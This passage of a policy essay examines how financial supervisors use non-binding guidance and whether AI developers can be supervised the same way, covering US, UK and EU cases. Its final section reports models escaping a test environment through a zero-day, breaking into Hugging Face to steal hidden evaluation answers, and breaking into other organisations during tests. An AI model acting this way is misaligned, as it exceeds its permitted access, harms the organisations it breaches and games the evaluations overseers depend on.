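That is persuasive for most of the hypothetical guidance, which describes how a bank might develop and test its models. It is less persuasive for the monthly comparison, which is the part that most resembles a rule and the part the agencies could most easily put into one.

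Tarullo accepts that an agency should not use guidance to introduce a new kind of numerical requirement, such as a minimum ratio of liquid assets, or to steer lending towards or away from particular industries. Within those limits, he wants courts to look less at any one document and more at how the agency controls its own staff. The agency's heads should approve major guidance and publish it, check that examiners apply it consistently, and give banks a meaningful internal review.

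Four years later, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) was less confident. He observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. When there were few rules, supervisors settled the trade-off between more lending and fewer bank failures themselves. Detailed rules on capital and liquidity now settle much of it, and it's unclear how much more supervisors should ask of banks. Tarullo wants supervisors to look for practices that undermine those rules' limits, but he doubts that supervision in its present form can do this reliably, even under leaders who want it to.

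This weakens the argument from delegation. Congress knowingly gave supervisors a job, but described it so loosely that an official could cite it to support almost any demand connected with risk.

### Who would have had a say?

Supervisors can also argue that publishing guidance makes their power more visible. Examiners will have views on how a bank should control an AI agent whether or not their agency publishes them. If it does, banks, journalists and legislators can at least read and criticise them.

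Raso (2010) conducted the first large-scale analysis of whether agencies use guidance to escape the rulemaking process and concluded that they do not do so frequently. This is some evidence against the charge of bad faith, but a firm that feels bound by guidance has still lost its chance to comment, whatever the agency's motives.

One problem with formal consultation is that it may favour wealthier organisations. Carpenter and several co-authors (2022) collected more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law on finance after the 2008 crisis. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful in getting what they asked for. But Steven Rashin's 2020 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and its success.

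Even if rich organisations dominate public consultations, less formal methods are not necessarily fairer. A consumer group that cannot match a bank's lawyers in a consultation has no part in the bank's meetings with its supervisor. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) describes a "vast subterranean world" of attempts to influence American financial agencies, in which many of the most powerful advocates legally avoid disclosure by calling their work lawyering.

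In *Guidance Documents and Regulatory Beneficiaries* (2006), Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reported that the EPA and OSHA alone listed more than 3,600 guidance documents from 1996 to 1999, and that agencies increasingly said they would usually follow what they had written. Mendelson argued in the Cornell Law Review in 2007 that this leaves the people regulation is supposed to protect, such as workers, patients and borrowers, worse off than the firms. A firm that dislikes guidance can refuse to follow it and argue its case if the agency takes action. People who think the guidance is too weak usually have no draft to comment on and no decision to challenge in court.

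*Procedural Safeguards for Agency Guidance* (Mantel, 2009) notes that guidance can also impose standards directly on those people. Suppose a supervisor encourages banks to use AI to stop fraud faster, and a bank responds by letting software freeze suspicious accounts. A customer whose wages are stuck for a week has a strong interest in the wording of that advice. Nobody consulted the customer, and the bank may not have objected, because most of the harm falls on the customer.

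### Congress and the lending guidance

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn the rule through a fast procedure. The three agencies that issued the guidance had never sent it to Congress. They said it was only a statement of policy, and pointed out that they had written in the document that it was not a rule.

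GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) accepted the agencies' argument that the guidance was a statement of policy that set no binding norm and did not determine the outcome of any examination. But the Act borrows a very broad definition of "rule", which covers statements of future policy as well as binding regulations, whatever the agencies call them. So the agencies had not needed to go through notice and comment, but they should have sent the guidance to Congress.

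The decision mattered beyond lending because bank regulators had rarely submitted any supervisory guidance, as Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO Determines Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance Is a Rule* (2017) noted. In May 2018 Congress used the Act to overturn a five-year-old Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans, which the GAO had also found to be a rule. Congress never voted on the leveraged lending guidance, which stayed in place for eight years after the GAO's decision.

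The OCC and the FDIC rescinded the leveraged lending guidance on 5 December 2025, along with the FAQ that had preceded banks' retreat from risky loans. OCC (2025) said the guidance had been too restrictive, had pushed lending to nonbanks and had covered some loans to financially strong companies. It also cited the agencies' failure to submit the guidance to Congress. The Federal Reserve had not rescinded its own version when White & Case published *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

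The two agencies promised to use notice and comment for any further guidance on these loans. But in the same press release, they set out eight principles that banks should consider in place of the old guidance. For example, each bank should write its own definition of a leveraged loan and apply it consistently. If the GAO's reasoning is right, those principles look like a rule too.

The Act gives elected politicians a veto over general guidance, but it does not require an agency to consult anyone or to show that firms are free to disagree. It also exempts rules that apply only to particular firms, so an agency could avoid the veto by giving the same instruction to one bank at a time.

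### The New York letters about the NRA

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Maria Vullo was head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That April, she sent them guidance letters that mentioned a "social backlash" against the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups, the ABA Journal reported. The letters encouraged firms to consider the risk to their reputations from dealing with such groups.

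The NRA sued, alleging that Vullo had also applied pressure in private. It said she had met executives of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that had underwritten NRA members' policies the department considered illegal. According to the NRA, she offered to be lenient about other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups.

A federal appeals court threw the case out. It thought that Vullo had written the letters in an "even-handed, nonthreatening tone", CBS News reported. In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously revived the lawsuit (Howe, *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise a group forcefully and try to persuade others to agree, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (JURIST, *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024).

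At that stage the Court had to assume the NRA's allegations were true, so it did not decide what happened at the meeting. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages in any case, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

The Supreme Court treated the Lloyd's meeting as context for the letters, and it was right to look beyond their wording. A firm reads a public letter in light of what its supervisor has told it privately, so a judge who sees only the letter may miss most of the pressure. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) calls the Court's approach confusing, since only Lloyd's and the department knew about the meeting. That is a fair point about how other insurers would have understood the letters.

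The ruling still leaves supervisors a lot of room. Bloomberg Government's *Financial Regulators See Win in High Court’s Narrow NRA Ruling* quotes Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, who thought the ruling did nothing to stop supervisors issuing guidance on reputational risk. It protects free speech, so a bank that merely finds guidance burdensome would gain little from it.

Tarullo's limit on steering lending is wider because it applies whether or not speech is involved, and it applies whichever political side wants to do the steering. After the Parkland shooting, Citigroup stopped working with shops that sold guns to minors or to people who had not passed a background check, and at least two senators criticised the bank. Tarullo argued that supervisors should not issue guidance to make banks serve such customers either. Almost any decision can upset somebody, so officials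 can use "reputational risk" as an excuse to regulate almost anything.

### The crypto pause letters

From March 2022 to May 2023, the FDIC sent private letters asking some banks to pause crypto-asset activities or not to expand them while it reviewed the risks. The FDIC's inspector general mentioned the letters in October 2023 and criticised the agency for not telling banks how long the review would take or what would end it.

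History Associates, a research firm working for the crypto exchange Coinbase, requested the letters under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June 2024 after the FDIC refused. The agency released about two dozen letters that December with large parts blacked out. The judge was dissatisfied, and the agency released fuller versions in January 2025. A month later, under new leadership, the FDIC published many more documents about its supervision of banks interested in crypto. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that most of these banks had stopped trying. In March the agency dropped its request that banks notify it before starting crypto activities.

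The FDIC had reasons to be careful. Several large crypto companies collapsed in 2022, and Silvergate, a bank that served many crypto companies, lost most of their deposits within months and announced in March 2023 that it would close. A short pause would have been easy to defend, but a pause with no end date has much the same effect as a ban, and the FDIC never issued a decision that a bank or a crypto company could challenge. Brito's warning about threats that are never reviewed fits this episode better than the history of self-driving cars.

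The lawsuit was about disclosure, so the court never decided whether the FDIC could lawfully ask for an open-ended pause. It set only a practical limit, which is that supervisors who write letters asking for such a pause now know that the public may read them.

### Two disputes in Europe

In October 2017 the European Central Bank (ECB) proposed that banks should fully cover new bad loans with their own money within two years if the loan was unsecured and within seven if it was secured, for example by a building. The ECB called this an expectation, but it gave the same deadlines to every bank it supervised.

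Antonio Tajani, president of the European Parliament, objected that new obligations for banks were a matter for legislators. The Parliament's lawyers agreed, saying the ECB could tell an individual bank to set aside more after examining its loans, but could not impose a general requirement on all banks. The ECB kept the numbers in its final text of March 2018, but postponed the start and stressed that they were a non-binding starting point for discussion with each bank.

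The European Commission had proposed binding law on the same subject a day earlier. The Parliament and the member states adopted it in April 2019, with more generous limits of three years for unsecured loans and seven or nine for secured ones. That August the ECB brought its expectations closer to the new law. No court ruled on the dispute, but it suggests a workable boundary, which is that a supervisor may use a number to start a discussion with a bank, but a number that every bank must meet belongs in legislation. The dispute also shows that it matters who decides, because the legislators allowed three years for unsecured loans where the ECB had chosen two.

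The EU's Court of Justice set a legal limit on guidance in case C-911/19. In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA) had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to ordinary customers. France's banking supervisor announced that it would comply and expected French banks to do the same. The French Banking Federation challenged that announcement in France's highest administrative court, arguing that the EBA had exceeded its powers. The French court then asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.

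On 15 July 2021 the Court held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul the guidelines, since they had no binding legal effect. But the banks could still challenge them in a national court, which could ask the Court whether they were valid. The Court said that judges should check strictly whether the EBA had stayed within the powers legislators gave it. It then upheld the guidelines because they were sufficiently connected to EU laws on bank governance. Michal Bobek, the Court's adviser in the case, had reached the opposite conclusion about the EBA's powers.

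European banks therefore have a clearer route to court than an American bank with an MRA, which may not count as a final decision that a judge can review. But the judgment came more than five years after the guidelines, and it depended on a national authority adopting them and a national court agreeing to refer the question.

### A published letter about AI and cyber security

The objection about missing authority is weak against a letter like the one the ECB sent in July 2026 on AI-assisted attacks. Legislators had already made banks responsible for managing technology risk, and faster security updates are plainly part of that. The connection to existing law is closer than the one the Court of Justice accepted in the French case.

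But each request in a letter needs its own connection to the law. An official can add a duty by choosing a stronger verb. The Australian regulator ASIC requested that its letter be put before boards, but its media release turned that request into a requirement.

A deadline for security updates would raise a bigger problem. If the ECB told every bank to install urgent updates within three days, and its staff accepted no other answer, it would repeat the dispute over bad loans. The ECB avoided this by letting each bank choose its own measures. Clear thresholds like those in the 2006 property guidance may get a quicker response from banks, but they also make guidance harder to distinguish from a rule.

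The NRA case does not prevent supervisors from giving ordinary advice on cyber security, which does not punish anyone for speaking. It could apply if a supervisor published a letter about risky AI suppliers and then privately pressed banks to drop a developer whose chief executive had criticised the government. Even without a free speech issue, such private pressure would resemble the crypto pauses, because the developer would lose customers without seeing the accusation, despite the letter being public.

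A letter from an American regulator to all banks would also have to go to Congress under the GAO's reading of the Congressional Review Act. The OCC could argue that its November 2026 framework for examiners is exempt because the Act excludes rules about an agency's own management and personnel. However, the GAO quoted one of the Act's sponsors, who said the Act covered instructions to staff that affect the public.

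The lack of consultation is the hardest objection to answer. A supervisor that writes to firms within a few weeks of a new threat cannot hold a meaningful public consultation first, and waiting for one could leave banks exposed. But urgency only justifies postponing the consultation. American law lets an agency make a rule without prior comment when the normal procedure is impracticable, and Tarullo notes that courts often expect the agency to take comments afterwards. A supervisor could likewise send its letter at once, invite comments over the next few months, and then publish a revised version with its reasons. Banks would probably send most of the comments, but customers whose accounts an AI security system had wrongly frozen would at least be able to comment too.

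## Can firms predict what guidance demands, and who answers for it?

A bank may accept that its supervisor has the right to send it a letter about AI and still not know what would satisfy the supervisor. If the bank guesses wrong, it usually bears the consequences, and judges are seldom willing to examine the letter.

### How guidance can reduce uncertainty or add to it

Guidance helps most when a regulator describes one acceptable way to meet a broad duty. A small firm can't tell from a law requiring "adequate" controls whether it needs two compliance officers or twenty. If the regulator describes an arrangement it considers adequate, the firm can copy it. The UK's FCA goes further. If a firm follows its general guidance in the circumstances the guidance covers, the FCA treats the firm as having complied with the underlying rule. In 2021, the Federal Reserve refused to give American banks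 similar protection.

Vague terms remove much of this benefit. Suppose a supervisor asks for "appropriate human oversight" of AI lending decisions. A bank could have employees approve every loan, check one in fifty, or read a monthly summary. The costs of these options differ greatly, and the bank may not learn which one its examiner had in mind until after it has decided whether to hire more staff.

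What guidance demands can also depend on which examiner visits. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the economist Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn, on a fixed timetable. Federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Because the timetable determined which examiners came, differences between the banks can't easily explain the gap. Those examiners mostly judged familiar things such as capital and bad loans, and examiners may well disagree more about an AI agent.

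An authority can also reverse its guidance. In 2006 the US Labor Department advised that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it decided that they were. Lenders sued because the department had not asked for comments first. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2015, reasoning that an agency that may issue an interpretation without notice and comment may also replace it that way. Congress had given employers a defence if they relied in good faith on the department's written interpretation, even if the department later withdrew it, but most guidance on AI comes with no such defence.

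### Guidance on AI that disappeared in 2025

In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American laws against discrimination at work, published advice on hiring software. It warned employers that they could be responsible for a discriminatory tool even if a supplier had designed it. It also explained a rough test called the four-fifths rule. If a tool accepts 60% of men and 42% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. That is below four-fifths, or 80%, so the employer should look for discrimination.

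The commission took its AI guidance off its website in late January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI. The Civil Rights Act had not changed, so an employer who took the removal as permission would have misjudged the risk. In May, a federal judge in California allowed an age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of a potentially nationwide group against Workday, whose software screens job applicants.

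The CFPB withdrew far more. On 12 May 2025, its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cancelled 67 documents, some from the agency's first years. The withdrawals applied from the day the notice appeared, so firms had no transition period. The NCLC (2025), a centre that supports consumer lawyers, counted 8 policy statements, 7 interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other items.

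One of the 39, according to the list in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, was Circular 2022-03, on how lenders that use complex algorithms must explain a refusal of credit. In it, the CFPB told other enforcement agencies that a lender must give the applicant specific reasons even if its model is too complicated for the lender to identify them easily. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm summary, refers to "multiple" withdrawn items about notices of credit refusal and AI or complex credit models.

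NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB's notice does not question the content or conclusions of any document it withdrew. The agency had started reviewing its guidance only in April, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), and it withdrew the documents while the review was still under way. It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", so lenders could not be sure the old advice would stay withdrawn.

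Suppose a lender in June 2025 wants to adopt a model that predicts defaults very well but can't give reliable reasons for turning someone down. The CFPB has just said that it will not rely on the circular, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its binding regulation still require specific reasons. Under the regulation, failing to reach a qualifying score is not specific enough. A rejected applicant has five years to sue, which is longer than a presidential term, and NCLC is already explaining to lawyers how to use the withdrawn documents in court. A cautious lender would therefore keep following the circular, even though a bolder competitor might use the model and never be caught.

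### The British argument about waiting

In the UK, MPs complained that firms had too little guidance. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems that might cause harm.

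Accountability matters because Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a financial firm. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, some firms had held back from using other companies' AI tools because they could not tell who would be accountable for automated decisions about customers. This uncertainty may have kept firms from using helpful tools as well as harmful ones.

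All three authorities rejected the criticism in replies that the committee published on 16 April (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*). The FCA argued that its rules already covered AI. It cited work including a 2024 paper on how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The FCA also mentioned the services in which firms can experiment with AI under its oversight.

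That reply answered only part of the complaint. Firms mostly knew that the rules applied, and had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific ones. But they found it hard to work out what the rules required in new situations, according to an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

The FCA then did much of what the committee had asked. In May it invited firms to send examples of good and poor practice by 19 June, along with views on what was stopping them from using AI (Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026)). The lobby group TheCityUK reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that some members saw value in non-binding worked scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. A review led by the FCA executive Sheldon Mills made seven recommendations and left the senior managers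 regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a web page of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision and its testing services. The page deals with the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, so it covers both of the committee's subjects. It appeared ten weeks before the committee's deadline. In November the FCA (2026) launched a collection of real examples of AI use in finance. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services.

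The advice came quickly but may not have been clear. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the October findings did little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Other lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* that the regulator was preparing to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 companies. If Rundle and these lawyers are right, firms could face enforcement over standards they still find unclear.

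Some of this uncertainty comes from guiding firms by example. A firm can learn from an example of good practice what the FCA liked elsewhere, but not the minimum it would have accepted. The FCA is unlikely to ask Parliament for more definite rules, because its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October that it would not advocate new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

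### What American bankers still could not tell

American banks had less to work with, because the April 2026 guidance on models left out generative and agentic AI. The American Bankers Association welcomed that guidance as making room for responsible innovation, so banks did not all regard the gap as a problem. But *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objected that the agencies had removed a poorly fitting framework without replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents. They might also ask who is accountable for each agent, and many banks could not name that person.

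A bank can't easily use the old methods either. Stanley reports that model validators find it nearly impossible to validate some of the new tools fully before use, because suppliers keep updating them and staff keep finding new uses for them. A bank can show an examiner test results for a credit model, but for a general-purpose assistant it has to devise a substitute without knowing whether the examiner will accept it. The OCC's November framework doesn't specify which answers would be enough.

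### Why courts seldom review guidance

Under American law, a firm can normally challenge an agency in court only over a "final" action. The Supreme Court said in 1997 that an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An agency that writes "this guidance does not bind anyone" can easily argue that the guidance has no such consequences. Judges may also make the firm wait until the agency has applied the guidance to it, and by then the firm may already face a penalty.

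The Supreme Court has been more willing to allow challenges where guidance leads to a specific decision. In 2016 it let a peat-mining company challenge the Army Corps of Engineers' finding that its land contained protected wetlands, without first risking fines or paying for an expensive permit application. The Court allowed this partly because a finding in the company's favour would have protected it from a government lawsuit for five years. A general letter about AI offers no such protection, so a bank would find it harder to show that it had lost anything.

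Banks face extra obstacles because Congress restricted the courts' power to interfere with regulators' enforcement orders, and because some supervisory judgments are too open-ended for a court to assess. A federal appeals court held in 2017 that judges could not review the capital component of a bank's rating, though it left open whether they could review other components. Since 1994 Congress has required the banking agencies to run internal appeals, but the law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in 2015 that banks rarely used them. The "delicate" relations with examiners described in the interviews may explain why.

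British courts will review guidance more directly. In 2011 the High Court heard a challenge by the banks' trade association to how the FCA's predecessor wanted firms to handle complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance. The court considered the substance of the case and ruled against the banks.

A right to sue would not necessarily make guidance easier to predict. Since 2024, American judges have had to interpret unclear statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. A firm may follow that reading carefully and still have a court find it wrong.

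### Why examination findings are secret

An American bank examination report remains the agency's property even in the bank's files. The bank generally can't publish it or show it to outsiders without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has exempted such material from disclosure since Congress passed it in 1966.

Supervisors have good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing a weak bank's faults could start a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. Publishing unrepaired security flaws would help criminals. Bankers may also talk more openly to examiners who keep what they hear confidential.

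But secrecy makes it hard for a bank to learn from anyone else's examination. Two banks might buy the same AI agent and receive opposite instructions about it, and neither would find out. The public also can't judge whether examiners are too strict or too lenient. The Federal Reserve released its findings on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. It does publish totals, such as the number of open findings at large banks and their broad subjects. Outsiders can see from these that technology is a common problem, but not what examiners wanted anyone to do about it.

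### Who takes the blame

A firm that loses money by following bad guidance will probably not recover it from the authority. In the leading American case, federal regulators informally advised a Texas savings institution on its daily business in the 1980s and helped choose new managers. It later became insolvent, and its former chairman, Thomas Gaubert, sued the government for $100 million. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the law protects officials' policy judgments from such claims, including judgments they make while supervising a company day by day. British law likewise protects the FCA from damages unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. A complaints commissioner can criticise the FCA and recommend a payment, but the FCA can refuse.

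These protections are defensible, since supervisors who feared a lawsuit after every failure might never give advice. But managers can be penalised personally, while an official who gives them poor advice about AI agents runs no comparable risk. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's botched move to a new computer system, partly because of how he had overseen a supplier. The FCA applied the same principle to AI agents in November 2026, when it reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)).

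When an authority publishes nothing, a court has no document to examine and usually no one can sue, so the pressure has to come from politicians. The Treasury Committee could not order the FCA to do anything, but it got written replies within three months and a publication on its chosen subjects within nine. The FCA might have published something anyway, though Latham & Watkins says in LawFuel that the FCA promised further guidance after the committee reported. Legislators can keep up this pressure on only a few subjects at a time, and they are more likely to notice missing guidance than to find flaws in a technical document.

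### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the proposed remedies deal with one or two of these faults, and some barely slow an authority down.

| Remedy | Fault it answers | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA's good guidance practices | Outsiders have no say; staff apply guidance differently | Months or years for a draft, but little in an emergency |
| The Administrative Conference's recommendations | Firms can't get exceptions or find withdrawn guidance | Staff time for each request; almost none for keeping old documents online |
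| Comment after publication | Nobody consulted the people affected | None at first, then staff time to read and reply |
| Expiry dates | Old advice stays in force | None at first, then a regular review |
| Published findings across firms | Secrecy; examiners who disagree | Weeks or months to compare firms and hide their identities |
| Turning stable guidance into rules | Easy reversal; weak court review | From about ten months to several years |

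The FDA's practices are the most developed. Congress wrote the basic requirements into law in 1997, and the agency adopted a regulation on them in 2000. For important new guidance, the FDA normally publishes a draft and takes comments before finishing it. Minor changes can take effect at once, with comments afterwards. Staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, which should reduce differences between reviewers.

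The regulation also lets the FDA skip the draft when waiting is not feasible, as it often did during the Covid-19 pandemic, so an agency can have a careful procedure and still move quickly. The normal procedure has worked less well. The guidance on software that advises doctors took almost six years, and the head of the drug centre was still correcting staff who thought guidance was binding.

A statute has helped the practices last. A safeguard that a president creates alone is as easy to reverse as the guidance it is supposed to control. In October 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to put all their guidance on searchable websites and let the public petition for changes, but President Biden revoked the order 15 months later.

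The Administrative Conference can only make recommendations. In 2017 it advised agencies to give firms a fair chance to argue for a different approach, and to explain their responses. In 2021 it advised them to keep withdrawn guidance online, clearly labelled. Keeping guidance online takes almost no staff time, and it would have helped employers who found the hiring guidance gone in January 2025, because the label could have included a note that the Civil Rights Act still applied. Hearing and answering firms' arguments takes more time, and there is little evidence yet on whether agencies that follow this advice treat firms more consistently.

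Inviting comments after publication suits an urgent letter, but agencies don't always respond to them. The GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a prior proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them but never responded to the comments on 26 of those. These rules were binding and a court could review them, so an agency would have even less reason to reply to comments on guidance. A supervisor should therefore promise a date for its reply when it sends the letter.

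Expiry dates would have dealt with the FDA's software draft of 1989. In Australia, most binding regulations already lapse after about ten years unless someone remakes them. This rule covers APRA's prudential standards but not its letters or practice guides, so nothing forces APRA to reconsider the instruments that are easiest to update. The FDA has set end dates for some of its guidance. In March 2023 it had 72 Covid-19 guidance documents in effect, and it announced which would end with the emergency, which would continue for another 180 days and which it would revise. Firms had at least two months' notice, unlike those that had relied on CFPB guidance.

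If guidance expires on a set date, officials may renew everything without reading it, or useful advice may lapse because nobody had time to review it. In 2021 the US health department adopted a plan to cancel its own regulations automatically if it did not review them on schedule. A new administration withdrew the plan the next year, before it took effect, partly because of the work involved. For AI guidance, a two-year limit with a warning six months before the end might be manageable, provided the authority does not issue too many documents.

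Supervisors could make private examinations more useful by publishing combined findings that don't identify any one bank. The FCA's October page does some of this, and the European Central Bank plans to share what it learns from comparing banks' action plans. But broad descriptions will not help much. Suppose a supervisor reviewed 40 banks and reported that 12 could not list the AI agents with access to their payment systems, and that it had issued formal findings to five of the 12 because their agents could send large sums without approval. Every other bank could then see roughly what leads to a formal finding. Rundle's reaction to the FCA's page suggests that supervisors often give less detail than this. It is also not yet clear whether firms change anything after reading about each other's mistakes.

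Making a rule takes longest and gives firms the most protection, because the authority has to consult, a court can review the result, and the authority's next leaders can't quickly repeal it. The EBA published guidelines on technology risk in 2019. The EU's legislators then covered much of the same ground in DORA, and in February 2025, once DORA applied, the EBA cut back its guidelines to avoid duplication. That process took more than five years, which is acceptable for a duty to test backups but too long for advice about a particular kind of AI agent. A rule can also keep a mistake in force, as the requirement for brake pedals in driverless cars did.

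American lending law already divides the work this way. A statute and a binding regulation require lenders to give rejected borrowers specific reasons. The CFPB used a circular to explain how that duty applies to complex algorithms, then withdrew the circular in a single day in May 2025. The duty itself remained in place.

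## Can AI developers be supervised by guidance as banks are?

The letters that financial supervisors sent in 2026 reach AI developers only through the banks that buy from them. A bank can ask a developer for audit rights, but it has no say in which dangerous abilities a new model acquires or how the developer tests for them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues on practical grounds that Britain should regulate AI developers directly. The government could then ask the few frontier companies once, rather than ask intermediaries thousands of times when they have neither the expertise nor the means to fix the problem.

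A supervisor who wrote to those few companies today would lack most of what makes banks pay attention.

| What bank supervisors have | For developers in the EU | For developers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A licence the bank could lose, and approvals it keeps needing | No licence, but the Commission can restrict a model's sale | No federal licence or approval |
| Examiners who visit regularly or work on site | Staff in Brussels who ask questions from a distance | Government testers who see models by agreement |
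| Access to almost any internal document | Documents, and access to models where necessary | What the company agrees to share, plus incident reports to California |
| Power to move from a finding to an order | Information requests, evaluations, required changes and fines | No federal equivalent, though California can sue |

The lack of a licensing requirement is probably the largest gap, because firms follow guidance most closely when they need an agency's permission for something. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal from the research centre GovAI, raises licensing as a possibility, and the campaign group ControlAI wants governments to allow developers to proceed only if they meet safety requirements.

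Staff numbers are another weakness. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, employed more than 140 people in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office was adding another 38 at the end of July. If 40 of these people worked only on supervising eight leading developers, there would be five people per developer. They would work in Brussels, while most of the engineers they wanted to question would be in California.

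### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU comes closer than anyone else to supervising AI developers as it supervises banks. Under the AI Act, companies that have released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Two informal documents explain how to meet these duties.

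Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Under it, they send the AI Office a report on each model and a framework describing how they manage serious risks.

The Commission wrote the second document itself. In *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it explains that a model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act. It consulted hundreds of outsiders before publishing them, which none of the financial authorities did before writing to firms about Mythos.

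Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign get easier treatment because the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. The law firm Paul, Weiss summed up the arrangement for clients as "The Code is King". Signing gives developers something close to the protection that British firms get from following the FCA's guidance.

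The Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The biggest American signatories joined in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. This is some evidence that the prospect of fines can persuade firms to act early, though signing takes much less effort than changing how a company tests its models.

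For that first year, the AI Office had few tools besides conversation. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission wrote that developers "are expected to informally collaborate" with the office's technical staff. A legal duty backed this supervisory dialogue, but there was no penalty yet. Outsiders can't judge how well it worked because the conversations were confidential, but the events of July 2026 were not encouraging.

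### Two breakouts and many questions

That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models exploited a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, they were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests.

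Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Gao (2026) reports the complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, along with the powers the Commission gained on 2 August to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

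These steps are more conditional than a bank examination, which can take place simply because a year has passed. The Commission needs a reason to evaluate a model, such as a developer's documents leaving its compliance unclear, or a systemic risk that officials want to investigate. But the Act also leaves room for negotiation, as bank supervision does. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands changes, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

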